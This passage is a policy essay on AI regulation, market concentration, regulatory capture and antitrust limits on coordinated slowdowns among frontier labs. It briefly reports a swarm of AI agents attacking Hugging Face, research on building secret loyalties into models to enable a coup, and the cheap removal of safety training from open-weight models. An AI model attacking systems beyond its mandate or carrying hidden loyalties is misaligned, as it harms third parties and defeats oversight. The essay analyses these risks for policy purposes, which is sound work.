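Statistics won't help with rules that cover only five or ten frontier developers, so the regulator should keep a file on each developer near the threshold, including those that abandon a model. It should record when training ended, when the model was released and what caused any delay, and it should interview the developers that abandoned a model.

The regulator should publish the plan in advance, including its forecast of compliance costs, so that nobody can pick the most convenient outcome afterwards. GDPR's effects appeared at different speeds. Concentration among website vendors peaked within a week, while the number of new apps was still low in 2020. The regulator should therefore collect data monthly around the start date. It could hold a first review in December 2028, mainly of exits and burden ratios, and a second in December 2030, mainly of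 entry and market shares.

Each review needs limits that trigger action when crossed. For example, the regulator could commit to changing the duties within six months if entry is at least 20% below what the comparison group implies and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. It could do the same if the median burden ratio in any size band exceeds 3% after a company's first year. The law should name the possible changes beforehand, such as a common fund for audits, or a gradual phase-in if mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden. If neither limit has been crossed by the second review, the regulator would have good reason to refuse further postponements and end some of the exemptions.

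## Deciding how much concentration to accept

Suppose a regulator follows the monitoring plan and finds that a safeguard cut the number of new companies by a quarter. It still has to decide whether to keep the safeguard. That loss may not be worth accepting for slightly fairer hiring software, but may be well worth accepting if the safeguard stops amateurs from using a model to make a pathogen. People also disagree about whether concentration is harmful at all, because some think a few AI developers are safer than many.

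### Would fewer developers be safer?

Belfield argues that governments can focus on five to ten companies because training the largest models takes huge data centers and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear exporters agree to control. Belfield would eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into one partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and expects it to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a technology giant or a single state.

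Competition may also make developers careless. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In their model, adding teams could make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helped a team more than skill did.

If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18% with 20 developers and 9.6% with ten. A safeguard that halved every developer's risk and kept all 20 in business would lower the chance about as much, to 9.5%. Having fewer developers would also reduce the risk by less than this calculation suggests if the ones that drop out are small and their models are too weak to do much damage.

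Belfield assumed that soaring costs would keep start-ups away from the frontier, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if they didn't. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, performed almost as well as the best American models. A rule that leaves five developers in the United States doesn't limit the number abroad.

### The danger of concentrated control

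In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a tiny group seize control of a state. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems could replace them. The group might use AI that obeys one leader, build a secret loyalty into a widely used model, or keep the strongest AI abilities for itself. A single merged project would make all of this easier, because no rival could notice or resist.

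Concentration can do harm without a coup. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that it threatens national security, economic equality and democracy, and they want governments to regulate the structure of the market in advance. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's terms of service work like public rules. The risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

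Vetted access to hacking models comes close to meeting all four conditions. A security researcher turned down by both Anthropic and OpenAI may have nowhere else to get a comparable model, and no outside body hears appeals. Marciniak doesn't think size is wrong in itself and accepts that large firms can provide reliable services cheaply. On this view, a safeguard that favors large firms is more acceptable if people can appeal or switch to another provider.

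### The open-weights letter

Supporters of open-weight models see them as a remedy for both problems. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 2 it had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

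The letter's signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers avoid depending on one provider. On safety, they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. They conceded that a developer can't take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

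Google and OpenAI signed too, although both make their money from closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied trying to shield the company from competition. He wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which he called a public good when they have no dangerous abilities. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect US AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses.

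Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while vaccines would take years to reach everyone.

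The evidence supports Amodei on one point. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models for less than $200, so teaching an open model to refuse requests offers little protection. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology, though they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Developers may therefore be able to make open-weight models safer, but only before release.

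Open models also only partly limit concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman write of the "false promise" of open-source competition, and Marciniak notes that apparently rival models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Nvidia, which supplies most of those chips, benefits whichever model succeeds. Still, the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access to open models may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

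### What the leading labs asked for

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can also weaken rules, which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on the subject, call "corrosive capture". They set a demanding standard of proof. A critic must explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) also accuses big business of shaping rules for its own benefit, but doesn't call this capture, arguing that big business has no need to capture rules it created.

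In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Amodei apparently wrote an August 2026 post, archived by the newsletter The Code, that describes Anthropic as "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and says the company objected to the bill's low size limit.

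Three of the largest companies opposed SB 1047, so it seems unlikely that they wanted it as a barrier. Their opposition fits corrosive capture better, since Newsom vetoed the bill and its successor, SB 53, was much weaker. But it doesn't prove corrosive capture, because many start-ups, investors and academics also opposed the bill.

OpenAI also changed its position on licensing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but said in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but supported SB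 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for a US-led coalition to set AI rules. Anthropic's Amodei also called for mandatory testing modeled on aviation safety. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the means to control the pace of automated AI development.

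On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slowing the growth of AI's abilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators at once. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

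Federal lobbying filings show how much a company spent and on which topics, but not which side it took. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta was the biggest spender, at about $24 million in 2024, but not the strongest advocate of rules. Political donations are better evidence of the firms' positions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

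### Capture or sincere concern?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But an industry may thrive under regulation while its smaller firms struggle.

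Spence's model of job applicants suggests a better way to examine motives. A company's action is evidence of its motives only if a company worried about abuse would act differently from a merely self-interested one.

| What happened | Self-interested explanation | Sincere explanation | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic backed SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue | It already did most of what the law required | It wanted its largest rivals bound too | Mostly sincere concern, since the law spares small rivals |
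| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Good publicity before selling shares to the public | Time to improve security and alignment | Mostly sincere concern, since the delay costs it some of its lead |
| Amodei sought government permission for safety talks between rivals | Companies that slow down together don't lose customers to each other | A company that slows down alone is overtaken | Both |
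| Anthropic wants mandatory tests for capable open-weight models | Tests would delay free competitors | Nobody can recall released weights | Both |
| OpenAI sought protection from state laws | Fewer duties and lower costs | One national standard is easier to follow | Both, though closer to corrosive capture |
| Officials briefed the largest developers on a confidential testing framework | They can prepare while others guess | Their models pose the greatest risk | Capture in its effect, though officials chose whom to invite |

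Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which weakens it as evidence. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the company's stock market listing. That also fits both explanations, since a company that believes its presence at the frontier makes AI safer needs the money to stay there.

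None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The most defensible reading is that Anthropic's concern is sincere and that many of its proposals would also help its business. Judging motives is of little use to a legislator anyway, because whether a proposal exempts small rivals depends on its text, not on what its sponsor intended.

### When safety agreements break antitrust law

Amodei's plan for companies to slow down together could break the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade, which Singh also cited against Project Glasswing. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output belong to this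 second group, and that a joint pause closely resembles one.

The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but companies have little reason to trust that others will stop. If they sign a formal pact, courts may treat it as illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal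 agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

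On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying users nationwide, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. A slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, and public support for an idea is weaker evidence than a contract. But they can also cite Altman's statement that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

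Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The request that reached Washington seems to have been wider, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

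In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several recommended business review letters, which Singh wanted Anthropic to use for Project Glasswing. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if agencies let safety excuse harm to competition, other social goals would become excuses too.

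The agencies can act now, because they are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to include safe harbors for work on AI safety and security, meaning defined conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, so the panel's preference seems right for joint testing and sharing information about dangers. But federal guidance is too weak to support a joint pause, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general and wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

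Felstead notes that a law ordering developers to stop at a defined danger level would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. US courts also generally let competitors lobby together for such a law, so the companies can ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they couldn't safely agree on among themselves. This again raises the question of regulatory capture, and Congress should get its evidence about where to set the danger level from people other than the companies the law would bind.

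### A way to decide

A legislator can work through the choice in three steps:

1. Name the harm the safeguard prevents, and estimate how much of it the safeguard would actually prevent.
2. Look for a design that gives the same protection with less concentration.
3. Pair the safeguard with a limit on the power it creates.

Mandatory testing of highly capable models before release is a useful example because Anthropic has proposed it and the US government already runs a voluntary and partly secret version. Anthropic lists hacking, biology and loss of control as reasons for testing, but this example covers only the danger that a model helps an amateur make a pandemic virus. The harm could be enormous, defenses take years to build, and few honest users need this kind of help.

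Several designs address that harm.

| Design | Protection | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models | Very little, since criminals would ignore it | Removes cheap alternatives to the leading firms |
| Ban all highly capable open-weight models | Strong against domestic releases, none against foreign ones | Removes the main check on closed models |
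| Full test of every new model at the developer's expense | Strong against domestic releases | Heavy fixed cost for small developers |
| Free quick test for every new model, full test only for those that score high | Slightly weaker | Small, except for models that fail |

The last design is best if the quick test is good enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that developers release 200 models a year, a quick test costs $10,000 and a full test costs $500,000. Fully testing every model would cost $100 million a year. If every model takes the quick test and only the 15 it flags take the full one, the total is $9.5 million. But if five of the 200 models are dangerous and the quick test misses 5% of dangerous models, it will miss one about every four years, which is too often if the danger is a pandemic virus. A stricter pass mark that flagged 40 models would raise the total to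 $22 million, still less than a quarter of the cost of fully testing every model. A levy on large developers' revenue could pay for it.

Some concentration would remain. If an open-weight model failed, its developer could retrain it without the dangerous material or offer it only through a monitored service. A small developer that couldn't afford either would lose its product, and only a few large companies would have models with the strongest biological abilities. That seems worth accepting for this harm.

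The safeguard also creates two kinds of power that need separate limits. The testing agency could block models for political reasons, so the law should let it refuse release only because of the named harm and let developers appeal. The companies that keep a restricted ability could favor their partners, so they should have to offer it to qualified vaccine researchers on equal terms, and outsiders should review any refusals. The companies could supply evidence about the tests but shouldn't vote on the pass mark.

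The law should also specify when a ban on release ends. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model from abroad, blocking a domestic one prevents almost no abuse but still removes a competitor, so the agency should have to reconsider the ban within weeks.

The same test should have a different consequence for models that can help with hacking, because a permanent ban would keep a useful tool from small defenders long after attackers had obtained a similar one elsewhere. The agency could require a delay of a few months, during which defenders get early access, and then let the developer release the weights.
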